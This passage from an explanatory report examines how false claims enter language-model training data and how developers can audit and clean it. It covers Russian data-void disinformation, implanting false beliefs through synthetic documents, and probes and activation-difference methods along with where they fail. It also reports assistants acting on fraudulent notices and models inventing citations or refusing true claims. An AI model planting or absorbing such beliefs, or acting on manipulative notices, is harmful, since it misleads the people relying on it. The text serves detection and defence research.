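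The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which built its questions from subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claims in 70% of answers and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and added a caveat. About a fifth of Claude's answers and a third of Mistral's presented the claim as true. The questions were chosen because they were likely to elicit such claims, so these rates can't be compared directly with the 5% from Alyukov and colleagues.

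One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral's eight answers ranged from "no evidence" to a plain yes. The claim was weeks old, so the models had almost certainly found it by searching.

Models could still be trained on the Pravda network's text. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited the network's sites, and most developers train on Wikipedia. Lautman also describes a Bloomberg report on leaked Russian plans for reference websites meant to end up in AI training data, though the plans aren't evidence that this worked.

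Testing open models without web search would give better evidence about the weights. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) audited four open models finetuned differently from the same base model. The model adapted for Ukrainian users was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when asked in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. A finetuned model's purpose is evidently a poor guide to which claims it will repeat, though the audit doesn't show that any claim came from Pravda.

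### Warnings that help a claim past a filter

Developers can try to remove false text before training. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, excluded a list of domains that includes the Pravda network and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. A blocklist catches only what the listed sites publish. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used trained coders to judge 2,183 search results in nine languages, and found that a blocklist missed most of the pages supporting Russian propaganda because mainstream sites carried it too. In a small test by GDI, blocking 191 sites removed them from nearly all of Claude's searches. The false claim was supported in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other, a sample too small to show a difference.

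A filter that reads the text can do better, but it has to distinguish a page that supports a claim from one that merely discusses it. The best language model Tonneau and colleagues tried reached an F1 score of 0.73. Smaller ones often classified a page as supporting propaganda just because it covered the same topic. Plausible false statements are also hard to catch. Zhang and colleagues expect their false comparisons to pass most filters, since they are ordinary English without the leftover formatting or abusive language that filters detect.

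A better filter of this kind will correctly identify a fact-check as rejecting a claim and let the fact-check through. That is right for a search engine, whose users can read the whole page. But finetuning can teach a model a plausible claim even from documents that call it false, so the filter may admit the claim to the training data because of the warning attached to it. It would also pass the oven company's bulletin, since the heading "withdrawn" shows that the company no longer recommends 60.

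Labelled falsehoods can also increase the amount of text that contains a claim. If ten newspapers debunk an invented story, a filter might remove the story but keep the ten articles that repeat it. Those articles usually add true statements too, because they explain what really happened. The withdrawn bulletin adds only the wrong figure, 60 newton metres. A filter that removed every document mentioning that figure would exclude the bulletin, but it would also discard a correction that reads "60 is wrong, use 16", which may be one of the few documents with the right figure.

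## Finding out that a model's belief has changed

No filter catches every false claim, so the oven company also needs to check the finetuned model. The tests it can run depend on its access to the model.

| Access | Tests it allows |
|---|---|
| Chat | Questions, tasks and arguments |
| Probabilities of single words | Comparing a true and a false answer, asking whether things are real or fictional |
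| Weights of the finetuned model | Truth probes, the Jacobian lens |
| Weights from before and after finetuning | Activation differences, Delta-Crosscoder |

### Questions and tasks

Questioning needs the least access and is closest to what technicians do. Direct questions can miss a claim that still affects the model's decisions, so an audit should also include tasks. But the wording of a task can reveal the claim. To test whether models believed the invented discovery about Fibonacci numbers, Slocum and colleagues asked them to improve a trading algorithm and mentioned that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentages. A model could agree without having trained on the discovery, so the researchers told the judge model to count only specific details that the task had not supplied. Similarly, "Is 60 newton metres enough for the burner fitting?" is a poor test question,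 since a model may accept the number just because the user mentioned it.

An auditor can test how firmly a model holds a claim by arguing against it, but only if the auditor also argues against true claims. Suppose the model gives up the figure of 60 after two objections. If it gives up correct figures just as easily, the test has measured how readily the model backs down, and the result is only weak evidence of what it learned from the bulletins.

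These tests only work on claims that the auditor already suspects. To find the others, an auditor has to ask more open questions.

### Asking a model for its surprising beliefs

Slocum and colleagues told finetuned models that they had recently been trained on something false and asked them to identify it. The models had difficulty doing this in a single answer but did better when a second model, which didn't know the subject either, questioned them over four turns.

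This ability had little to do with recognising falsehood. When the researchers described the recent training as true information, the models named the implanted claim about as often as when they described it as false. Apparently the subject came up easily after so much training on it. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data made the models less likely to name the claim, and putting the masked marker in front of each synthetic document almost completely stopped them from naming it.

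Asking models whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs worked much better, and they often stated the implanted claim. The researchers traced this to the training documents, which used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. The documents tended to present the claim as unexpected but true, so a question about surprising beliefs resembled the text from which the models had learned the claim. The researchers advise anyone who builds test models this way to keep such wording out of the documents.

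Asking the model whether it holds any surprising beliefs would probably not help the oven company, because the withdrawn bulletin gives 60 newton metres as a routine instruction. It might work better for claims from sensational news stories. In either case, a model that reports no surprising beliefs could still have learned a false claim.

### Truth probes

A model's activations are the numbers that its layers produce while it processes a text. A truth probe is a linear probe, the kind of simple classifier that Laubrock used on negated sentences, trained to separate true statements from false ones. It computes

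p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer, usually after the last token of a statement, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and the constant b, and uses σ to convert the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b so that p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The model itself doesn't change.

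Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on 200 statements about which category a real thing belongs to, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company or an artist. They then applied the probes to statements about the implanted claims. A claim counted as believed only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. After SDF, most claims outside the egregious group met this criterion.

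It also happened when the false claim was only in the system prompt, although models often drop such claims when challenged. Telling the models to scrutinise their beliefs lowered the probe's readings more for prompted models than for finetuned ones, so a single reading can't show how deeply a model holds a claim.

A probe also can't show that a claim is false. It measures whether the model represents a statement the way it represents other statements it treats as true. If the oven company used a probe to search its archive for errors after finetuning, the probe would tend to miss the errors the model had learned best. The choice of training statements can also make a probe unreliable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) finds that a truth probe can fail even when another linear probe could still read the truth from the activations. A probe fitted only on cases where the model gives a prescribed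 answer can't distinguish the truth from that answer.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test they call adversarial probing, which looks for any direction in the activations that distinguishes the false claims from true ones. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one Llama model with 8 billion weights, and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained it. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained a probe on statements about the other 59, labelled by whether they were true, and tested it on statements about the remaining subject.

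The probes classified most of the implanted false claims as false, but they failed to flag every claim about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. In this test, the probes could not distinguish the most plausible implanted claims from genuine knowledge.

The researchers included the 20 true claims so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic or recent training text. When they left these claims out, the probes caught more of the claims about events before the cutoff but still missed every claim about later events.

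A model does not necessarily disbelieve a claim that a probe can pick out. The researchers split one probe's direction into parts that respond to recognisable subjects. Some responded to conspiracy theories and false geography, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something was normal or unusual. The probe may therefore have partly relied on the surprised tone of the synthetic documents.

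The oven company should expect little help from truth probes, because its burner torque is probably as new to the model as an event after the training cutoff. The test covered only linear probes at a single layer of a fairly small model, so a better detector may exist, but it would still require many claims that the auditor already knew were false.

### Looking for words that mean "false"

The Jacobian lens gives a more readable result, because it turns activations into words. Sutradhar and Roger used a list of 50 English and Chinese words for falsehood, and counted how many of the lens's ten most favoured tokens at each layer were on it. The table gives the average count over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B, just after the model has processed a claim in its prompt.

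| Model | Claim in the prompt | Words for falsehood among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Finetuned on one false claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Finetuned on one false claim | The claim it trained on | 0.006 |

An auditor could test a suspect claim on the model before and after finetuning and look for a drop like the one from 0.534 to 0.006. The test would miss a claim that the original model never treated as false. If the original model knows nothing about the burner fitting, it probably produces few words that treat 60 newton metres as false, so there would be no large drop to find.

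The researchers had fitted the lens on the original model, and finetuning might have changed the activations so that the lens no longer worked. To check, they fitted new lenses on the models they had trained to believe claims that appear in a special field of the prompt, and the results stayed the same.

The lens is less useful for ranking claims within one model. In the model trained to believe the field, a claim's count did not predict whether the model would keep asserting it after a user objected twice. After further training that rewarded the model for using claims without citing the field, it was somewhat less likely to keep asserting claims with higher counts when a user objected (a rank correlation of −0.37).

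### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor needs a statement to test with a probe or a lens. If the auditor has the weights from before and after finetuning, the difference between the two models can suggest what to look for.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, they subtracted the earlier model's activations from the later model's and averaged the result for each of the first five tokens:

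δ = average of (h after − h before)

The web text is unrelated to the finetuning data. Differences between individual samples mostly cancel out in the average, which leaves whatever finetuning has added to the activations regardless of the text.

The researchers read δ by translating it into tokens and by adding a multiple of it to the finetuned model's activations while the model was writing. With this addition, a model trained on the false cake claim responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by starting something like a cake-baking manual.

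To test how informative this was, they gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had been finetuned on. Twenty of the models had been trained on synthetic documents about a false claim. The others had learned things like bad medical advice or a guessing game. The agent could also send five prompts to both versions of each model.

| Agent | Found at least the broad subject | Found most of the details |
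|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The method is good at finding a subject nobody suspected, but it often misses the specific claim. An auditor who learns that a model was trained on a lot of text about cakes still has to question the model to find the 450°F claim.

The comparison can use an older version of the model than the one that was finetuned. In tests on five false claims and two models, the agent did about as well when it compared the finetuned model with a version that had only been pretrained, even though the differences then also included everything the model had learned while being trained as an assistant.

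### Why the traces appear and how they fade

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict all of them slightly better by representing cakes all the time, even before the text mentions any, and nothing in the dataset penalises this.

They tested this by resetting the activations along δ to their earlier values. If u is δ scaled to length 1, the new activations are

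h′ = h after − [(h after − h before) · u] u

which leaves every other direction unchanged. This made the finetuned models worse at predicting the synthetic documents, so the constant signal had been helping there. In two of the three models, it also made them better at predicting ordinary web text. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse, but it reacted about as much when the researchers reset other directions.

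Mixing web pages into the finetuning data should then weaken the traces, because a model that represents cakes on every page will predict the other pages badly. The researchers held the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and mixed in up to 80,000 web pages. As few as 4,000 pages made the traces much weaker. With 40,000, the agent's average grade was no longer higher than the grade for identifying the broad subject.

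As the researchers added web pages, belief in the false claims also declined in Llama 3.2 1B, but it fell much less in the other two models. Slocum and colleagues also found that extra web text could reduce the traces while preserving the belief. A false belief can therefore exist without a readable trace, and developers often mix in ordinary text for unrelated reasons. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the kind of broad finetuning that turns a model into an assistant.

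Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, use a more elaborate comparison. A crosscoder describes the activations of two models with a shared dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The usual training rewards it for reconstructing activations accurately, so it spends most of its capacity on what the models have in common and can miss a small change. Delta-Crosscoder reserves most of the dictionary for differences and adds this term to the training loss:

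‖(b − a) − (W after − W before) z‖²

Here a and b are activations from the earlier and later models, z contains the strengths of the directions reserved for differences, and the two W matrices turn those strengths back into each model's activations. The term is small when the reserved directions account for what finetuning changed.

The researchers tried the method on ten finetuned models, two of which had learned the false claims about cakes and the Kansas vote. In all ten, it found at least one direction that changed the model's behaviour in the expected way when they strengthened or weakened it. The best older crosscoder did so in six. In the cake model, the text that most activated the direction contained words like "baking" and "temperature" and the number 450, so the direction represented something more specific than a broad subject. Adding it to the original model's activations made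 that model agree too that bakers recommend 450°F.

A method that searches for differences between models might report some that don't exist. To check for this, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model. On a scale where 0.5 means that a direction is equally strong in both models, all the reserved directions fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out. A comparison with a model finetuned on harmless text would have been a harder test, since an auditor's two models are never identical. The method also had to be trained on about 200 million tokens of text, which is a lot of work if a company already knows that its model was finetuned on oven bulletins.

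### Damage beyond the claim itself

To measure how far SDF weakens a model's sense of what is real, Sutradhar and Roger asked whether each thing was real or fictional, started the model's answer with "It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

They averaged p over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. Each set paired 24 fictional things with real ones of the same type, for example the invented mineral orrenite with olivine. Separation is the average p for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones, so 1 means perfect discrimination. The figures for finetuned models are averages over 25 models, each trained on one false claim.

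| Fictional things | Model | Average p, real | Average p, fictional | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous fiction | After ordinary SDF | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Newly invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Newly invented | After ordinary SDF | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The models became much more likely to accept invented things as real, probably because their training documents had confidently described things that don't exist. They still accepted real things. The model trained to treat a field in its prompt as true kept a separation of 0.842 on the newly invented things.

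This test is quick and needs only the probabilities of two words. It doesn't show which claim a model learned, and a model can score well and still have learned a false one. The oven company's bulletins describe real burners but contain a few wrong figures, and errors of that kind may not have this effect at all.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked for similar damage with truth probes. Its author finetuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights on synthetic documents about one of three false claims: the cake recipe, an invented dwarf planet, and mathematics whose results depend on location. A probe then rated 40 simple statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China or that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The table shows the average ratings for the larger model.

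| Finetuning data | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| False cake recipe | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Invented dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Variable mathematics | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Travel booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary maths problems | 0.80 | 0.05 |

In the last row, ordinary maths problems narrowed the gap between true and false statements by 0.13, nearly as much as the average of 0.15 for the false claims. This counts against the author's conclusion that false claims in particular make truth and falsehood harder to separate. Training on an unfamiliar kind of text may be enough to cause the change. The author did not train a model on synthetic documents about true claims, which would have helped to settle this. The experiment used 40 statements and two small models, so it is a reason to look for damage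 but weak evidence about its cause.

The same experiment also shows why a probe reading needs to be compared with one from the original model. Before any finetuning, the probe already rated the claim about the invented dwarf planet at 0.85 in the larger model and 0.94 in the smaller one. An auditor who had only the finetuned model would see a high reading and might wrongly attribute it to the finetuning.

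The tests also covered statements that a false claim would make more likely if it were true. In the smaller model, the ratings of these statements rose after training on all three claims. In the larger model, training on the cake recipe raised the rating of the claim by 0.38 but barely changed the ratings of the related statements. An auditor who tests only related statements could therefore miss a claim that the model has learned.

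### An audit with the original model and the data

Suppose the oven company has kept the original model and the full archive. It can take the suspect claims from its withdrawn bulletins, so it doesn't have to search for them. For each claim, it writes two direct questions in different forms, a task that depends on the figure, and a question that mentions the withdrawal. It also writes similar questions about figures from current bulletins to measure how well the model has learned the archive in general.

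The company then trains another copy of the original model with neutral text in place of the withdrawn bulletins. This requires a second training run, but it is the best way to find out whether those bulletins caused a wrong answer. All three models answer each question 20 times with search switched off and no bulletins in the prompt. For the burner fitting, the models choose between a torque wrench that goes up to 25 newton metres and one that starts at 40. These results are invented.

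| Model | Answers giving 60, out of 40 | Large wrench chosen, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 9 |
| Finetuned with neutral text | 2 | 8 |
| Finetuned on the full archive | 19 | 10 |

Here the model learned to state 60 from the withdrawn bulletins, but there is no sign that they changed its choice of wrench. The original model already picked the wrong wrench about half the time, so a company that tested only the finetuned model might have blamed the bulletins for those errors too. If both finetuned models had often answered 60, the figure would probably have come from another document, such as an old parts catalogue, which the company could look for in the archive.

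With a few hundred claims, some differences will arise by chance. Before acting on the claims that stand out, the company should retest them with newly worded questions.

Next, the company can compare activations on ordinary web text. It would expect to find words about ovens and burners and would learn nothing new from them, but an unrelated subject, such as a diet product, would be a reason to search the archive for text that doesn't belong there. If the company mixed many web pages into the training data, finding no trace would mean little. It could also run the real-or-fictional test on real and invented oven parts, since a model that accepts invented parts as real could send technicians looking for them.

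### An audit through a chat window

A hotel chain that pays to use the finished assistant has neither the original model nor the bulletins, so it can't measure what finetuning changed. It can still check whether the assistant's answers are right.

The chain needs to check each figure against an independent source, such as the printed manual that came with the oven. It should start with the figures that would do the most harm if wrong, and ask the assistant for each one in a direct question, in a maintenance checklist, and as part of a task. Asking the assistant for its source is not enough, because finetuned models have cited researchers who don't exist.

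The chain has to ask the assistant each question many times, in fresh conversations. If the assistant gave the wrong torque in 10% of its answers, the chance of seeing no wrong answers in 30 attempts would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty correct answers are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 10%, but only for that wording and the current version of the assistant. If the assistant can search or retrieve documents, the chain should also test it with those features off where possible, because a retrieved bulletin can lead it to give the correct torque even if it would give the wrong one from its weights alone.

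If the assistant answers 60, the chain can't tell whether the figure came from finetuning, pretraining or a document the assistant retrieved. It can report the error to the oven company, which has the data to trace it. For figures that appear in no manual, the chain can check whether the assistant's answers are consistent, but a model that has learned a false figure well will also repeat it consistently.

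## Preparing finetuning data and deciding what to trust

The oven company chooses the training data, so it can prevent a wrong figure, while the hotel chain can only report one. The oven company has five options for handling a document it knows to be false.

| Option | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the document out | Any sound advice in it is lost too | Copies of the claim remain elsewhere, and the model has no right answer to give |
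| Replace the claim with the true version | Somebody has to know the true version | Related false statements survive the edit |
| Keep it with a warning | Almost nothing | The model learns the claim anyway |
| Keep it with a trained tag | Many labelled examples | The tag works only partly, or the claim returns when a question resembles the tag |
| Leave it out and supply text in the prompt when needed | A search system has to run with every question | The search finds nothing, or finds an old version |

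Warnings did little to stop models from asserting plausible false claims in the experiments with synthetic documents, and the evidence for trained tags comes from small models and artificial data. Neither method is good enough for values such as a torque setting or a dose. The other three options have better support, and a company can combine them.

### Leaving documents out

The best evidence on removal comes from pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to produce models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strict filter removed any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter, used only in the last stage of training, passed such documents to a small classifier for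 a second judgement. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that didn't list the possible answers, and their general knowledge did not suffer. They also resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of finetuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. By contrast, circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, quickly stopped working after finetuning on unrelated Wikipedia text.

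O'Brien and colleagues think filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. A wrong torque fits that description, but their filter selected documents by subject. A blocklist can find every bulletin about burner fittings without separating those with a torque of 60 from those with a torque of 16. The oven company therefore has to rely on its "withdrawn" headings and a separate search for documents that repeat the withdrawn advice.

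The researchers also added false biology to the training data, hoping to suppress the real knowledge further. This brought no convincing benefit, and finetuning filtered models on the false texts often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect the texts familiarised the models with biology, which made the answers easier to guess.

Removing a whole bulletin because of one false figure also discards the rest of its content. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and tried to prevent them from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They either masked the loss on medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a placeholder. For the same reduction in medical ability, filtering tokens preserved more biology knowledge than filtering documents.

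The advantage of token removal over document filtering grew with model size. A model trained on unfiltered data needed about 1/30 of the computation to match the largest document-filtered model on medical text. It needed only 1/7,000 to match the largest model trained with token removal, which had therefore learned far less medicine.

With this method, the oven company could hide "60 newton metres" and keep the rest of the bulletin. However, the next sentence might read "This is five times the torque of the pilot fitting", and the pilot fitting's torque is 12 newton metres. Unless the company hides that sentence too, the model trains on a false comparison from which it could work out 60. Rathi and Radford removed an entire field of knowledge and did not test single false claims.

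A team can't use training loss to judge whether such cleaning is worthwhile, because loss doesn't measure whether text is true. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that a model with a billion parameters reached its lowest loss when trained on the full pool of web text rather than a filtered subset.

### Replacing the claim

Replacing false posts with corrected ones can mostly stop a model from repeating a false story without teaching it the right number, as happened with the corrected bushfire posts that Tian and Rizoiu used.

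If the company can't correct everything at once, it should start with errors that many documents share. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one, but that this may fail when the errors are consistent. Its simplest case is a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Suppose half of all statements about a fitting are right and the wrong half is divided equally among N different figures:

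P(right figure) = 0.5, P(each wrong figure) = 0.5 / N

Suppose half the documents have the correct figure, 16, and the other half have a wrong one. If the wrong figures come from five different typing errors, each equally common, the model gives each a probability of 0.1. If they all have 60 instead, the model gives 60 a probability of 0.5, the same as 16. Withdrawn instructions are likely to spread a single wrong figure in this way because they were once official and people copied them.

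The same arithmetic can mislead an auditor. With five typing errors, the model prefers 16 to each wrong figure in a direct comparison but still gives a wrong figure half the time, so a test should also count the answers the model writes.

When nobody knows the true version of a claim, the company can replace it with a statement that the information is missing, such as "There is no current torque for this fitting, so call the service desk." *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports this approach. It found that the answers a model learns to give to unfamiliar questions in finetuning influence its answers to other unfamiliar questions, so developers can relabel the unfamiliar finetuning examples "I don't know". Relabeling is harder for long answers, which have to omit what the model doesn't know and keep what it does.

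### Supplying the text in the prompt

A model can use information in its prompt even if filtering removed that information from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and models trained on filtered data answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood finetuning on the subject combined with a prompt that contained the answer.

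That is a weakness if the aim is to withhold dangerous knowledge, but it is useful for the oven company as long as the search returns the current bulletin and not a withdrawn one.

The model may miss errors even when the text is in its prompt. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) put 2,685 false statements into prompts that asked models to verify them or provide information, and concluded that the models responded to errors ambiguously and ineffectively. The company's ordinary search index should therefore contain only current bulletins, with a separate archive for staff who need a bulletin's history.

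### Verified facts and familiar facts

Removing false text doesn't guarantee accurate answers, even if everything left is true. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) finetuned three older models with about 7 billion weights to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. Some training text came from Wikipedia. The models themselves generated the rest, and the researchers removed doubtful claims from it either by checking each claim against Wikipedia or by using a truth probe, whose output they treated as what the model believed.

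The table shows the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported when the models defined new medical terms.

| Finetuning text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 43.6 | 33.2 |
| Wikipedia | 56.8 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| Model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 60.9 | 54.6 | 57.9 |
| Model's own text, filtered by its beliefs | 68.8 | 60.7 | 65.1 |

Models made fewer errors after finetuning on text they already believed than after finetuning on verified text, although the believed text contained more false claims. The researchers suspect that Wikipedia includes many facts the models don't know, and that training on these teaches a model to make confident statements about unfamiliar subjects. In line with this, filtering text by whether the models believed it generally helped most with subjects that rarely appear in web text.

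The models became more accurate but gave less detail. Llama 2's medical definitions shrank from about 68 claims to nine, and it declined to answer about 17% of the time, which it had never done before. Shorter answers explain part of the gain, since training on a random selection of claims also raised Llama 2's score, to 41.2%. But the researchers kept the number of claims in the training texts equal, so length can't explain why filtering by belief did best.

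These results concern subjects that a model has already learned something about. The oven company is finetuning because its model hasn't learned the bulletins, so a belief filter could discard the correct 16 as unfamiliar. In one case, Llama 2's probe rejected every claim from the Wikipedia biographies. The filter would also keep any falsehood that the model already treats as true. It might help choose general conversations that teach the assistant how to answer, but the company still needs an outside check for its torque figures.

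### Training a model to doubt

Developers can also train a model to be suspicious of the text it receives, but a model may act on text it doesn't find credible. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that could take simulated actions, such as making a payment or changing a calendar. Five models first rated the credibility of 196 false notices on a scale from 1 to 7. When asked to act on notices they had rated 3 or lower, they did so in 27 to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

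The researchers then finetuned two models on 249 false notices, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine ones, each paired with the requested action. They tested the models on 204 real-world attacks, taken from fact-checking archives and fraudulent text messages, and on 203 genuine requests.

| Model | Rated the notice first | Harmful actions, before → after | Correct genuine actions, before → after |
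|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 77.5% → 27.3% | 97.5% → 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 92.2% → 70.9% | 97.5% → 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 86.8% → 15.5% | 97.5% → 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 93.6% → 43.8% | 97.5% → 99.0% |

The training worked much better when the model had to rate the notice before acting, but Gemma then failed on about one in six genuine requests. Without the rating, both models kept nearly all their usefulness but carried out many more harmful actions, and Llama's results varied greatly between training runs.

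The researchers also trained comparison models on only the genuine notices. These models acted on 97 to 99% of the attacks, more than before any finetuning. A dataset in which the assistant always does as asked can apparently make it more likely to obey false messages, even if every example is sound.

A warning in the prompt takes fewer resources than finetuning but can reduce correct behavior more. It lowered Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions on the false notices from 29% to 7%, but it also lowered correct actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%.

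A wrong torque value doesn't look like a scam, so the most relevant results are those for false notices about schedules, places and procedures. Gemini refused every false request for a payment or password, but it acted on 48% of these routine notices, even though it rated their credibility at 1.7 on average. Kanaan and colleagues put the false text in the prompt, so they did not test whether a model trained to doubt would resist learning a false claim in later finetuning.

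### A hospital archive with 300 withdrawn notes

Suppose a hospital wants to finetune an assistant for its staff on 10,000 internal notes about drugs and procedures, 300 of which it has withdrawn. The counts and results in this example are invented.

The hospital first saves an untouched copy of the archive and lists each note's number, date, status and any replacement. The status may exist only in a database field, as with retracted papers in PubMed, so exporting the text alone would lose it. Clinical staff then sort the withdrawn notes by the reason for withdrawal.

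| Reason for withdrawal | Notes | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A newer note gives the right value | 130 | Rewrite the claim to match the newer note |
| One passage is wrong | 80 | Correct the passage and everything that depends on it |
| The advice is unsafe and has no agreed replacement | 50 | Remove the note and add examples that refer staff to the pharmacy |
| The note duplicates another, and its content is right | 40 | Remove the extra copy |

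The 210 corrections take 35 hours at ten minutes each. A hospital can spare that much time, but a developer with millions of web pages couldn't take the same care with each one.

Next, the hospital has a language model compare the other 9,700 notes with a list of the withdrawn claims, because a keyword search could miss the same error in different words. For example, one withdrawn note gave a dose of 50 mg when the right dose was 15 mg. Another note might express that error as "ten 5 mg tablets", which a search for "50 mg" would miss.

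Suppose that 50 of these notes repeat a withdrawn claim, and that the model finds 90% of them but also flags 2% of the good notes. It flags 45 bad notes and 193 good ones, so staff have to read 238 notes, and five bad ones remain in the data. A more sensitive setting would find more of the bad notes but also flag more good ones. Because bad notes are so rare, most flags will be wrong even if the model is quite accurate.

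After removing 90 withdrawn notes, the hospital trains on 9,910 notes and the added examples. If it converts the notes into questions and answers, it corrects them first, and staff check a sample of the results for new mistakes. The hospital also adds the current notes to a search index, so the assistant can retrieve the relevant note and display it with any dose it states.

Before seeing any results, the hospital sets limits for its release tests:

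- With search off, the assistant must not repeat any of the 260 withdrawn claims in direct questions or in tasks such as preparing a medication plan.
- It must answer at least 95% of questions about current notes correctly with search on.
- It may refuse no more than 2% of routine requests.
- When testers deliberately put a withdrawn note in the prompt, it must point out the withdrawal and not use the dose.

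In the first round, the assistant repeats four withdrawn claims and refuses 9% of routine requests. Staff trace three of the claims to notes that the checker missed. They can't find a source for the fourth, so they test the original model, which gives the same wrong answer. That error came from pretraining, so cleaning the archive further won't remove it. The hospital adds varied examples that state the right value.

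The refusals probably come from the examples that refer staff to the pharmacy. The hospital removes some of these examples and adds similar questions that the assistant should answer. It then retrains the model and tests it again with reworded questions, because the old ones have already influenced the data.

When the hospital withdraws another note after release, it can remove the note from the search index the same day, but the model's weights will not change until the next training run. Until then, the software can block answers about that dose or send questions about it to a pharmacist.

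### What official texts require

The most detailed official advice on training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), non-binding guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with two other US agencies and partners from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends recording where data came from, signing each revision, checking that the accompanying information is complete, and finding near-duplicates. These steps would help the hospital keep a note together with its status.

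The guidance also tells developers to remove inaccurate information from training data as far as feasible. If there are only a few bad examples, it suggests adding enough sound data to outnumber them. It does not cover documents that pair a false claim with an accurate warning. A developer who followed the advice literally would remove the claim, but another might think the warning was enough.

The current text of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training data for high-risk AI systems to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Developers must also have suitable practices for preparing data, including labelling, cleaning and updating it.

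The act doesn't mention labelled falsehoods either. A supplier could argue that an archive with accurate "withdrawn" headings contains no errors, because each heading correctly describes its document. That argument is weak if the archive is meant for training a model, since the model can learn the wrong dose despite the heading. The words "in view of the intended purpose" give a regulator some room to reject the argument.

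These data rules do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI connected with products already covered by certain EU product laws. Whether the hospital's assistant counts as high-risk depends on what it is for.

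### What users can infer and suppliers should disclose

A user can learn very little about whether a claim is true from how confidently a model states it or from asking the same question again. A user who needs a torque value or a dose should look for a current document that states it.

Live sources help when a reliable page covers the exact question and the user can open it, and they help less where such pages are scarce. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested a system that searched for evidence before judging claims from different regions. The system was most accurate on claims from the United States and did poorly in languages with little web text, such as Igbo, whether or not it searched. When the evidence was slightly ambiguous or incomplete, the model often called true claims false and refused to write about them. A refusal after a search is therefore weak evidence that a claim is wrong.

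Before an assistant acts on a message, it helps to ask the assistant whether the message looks trustworthy. In tests by Kanaan and colleagues, leaving out this question raised the rate of harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average. The user should still check the message independently, because the models often acted on notices they had just rated as untrustworthy.

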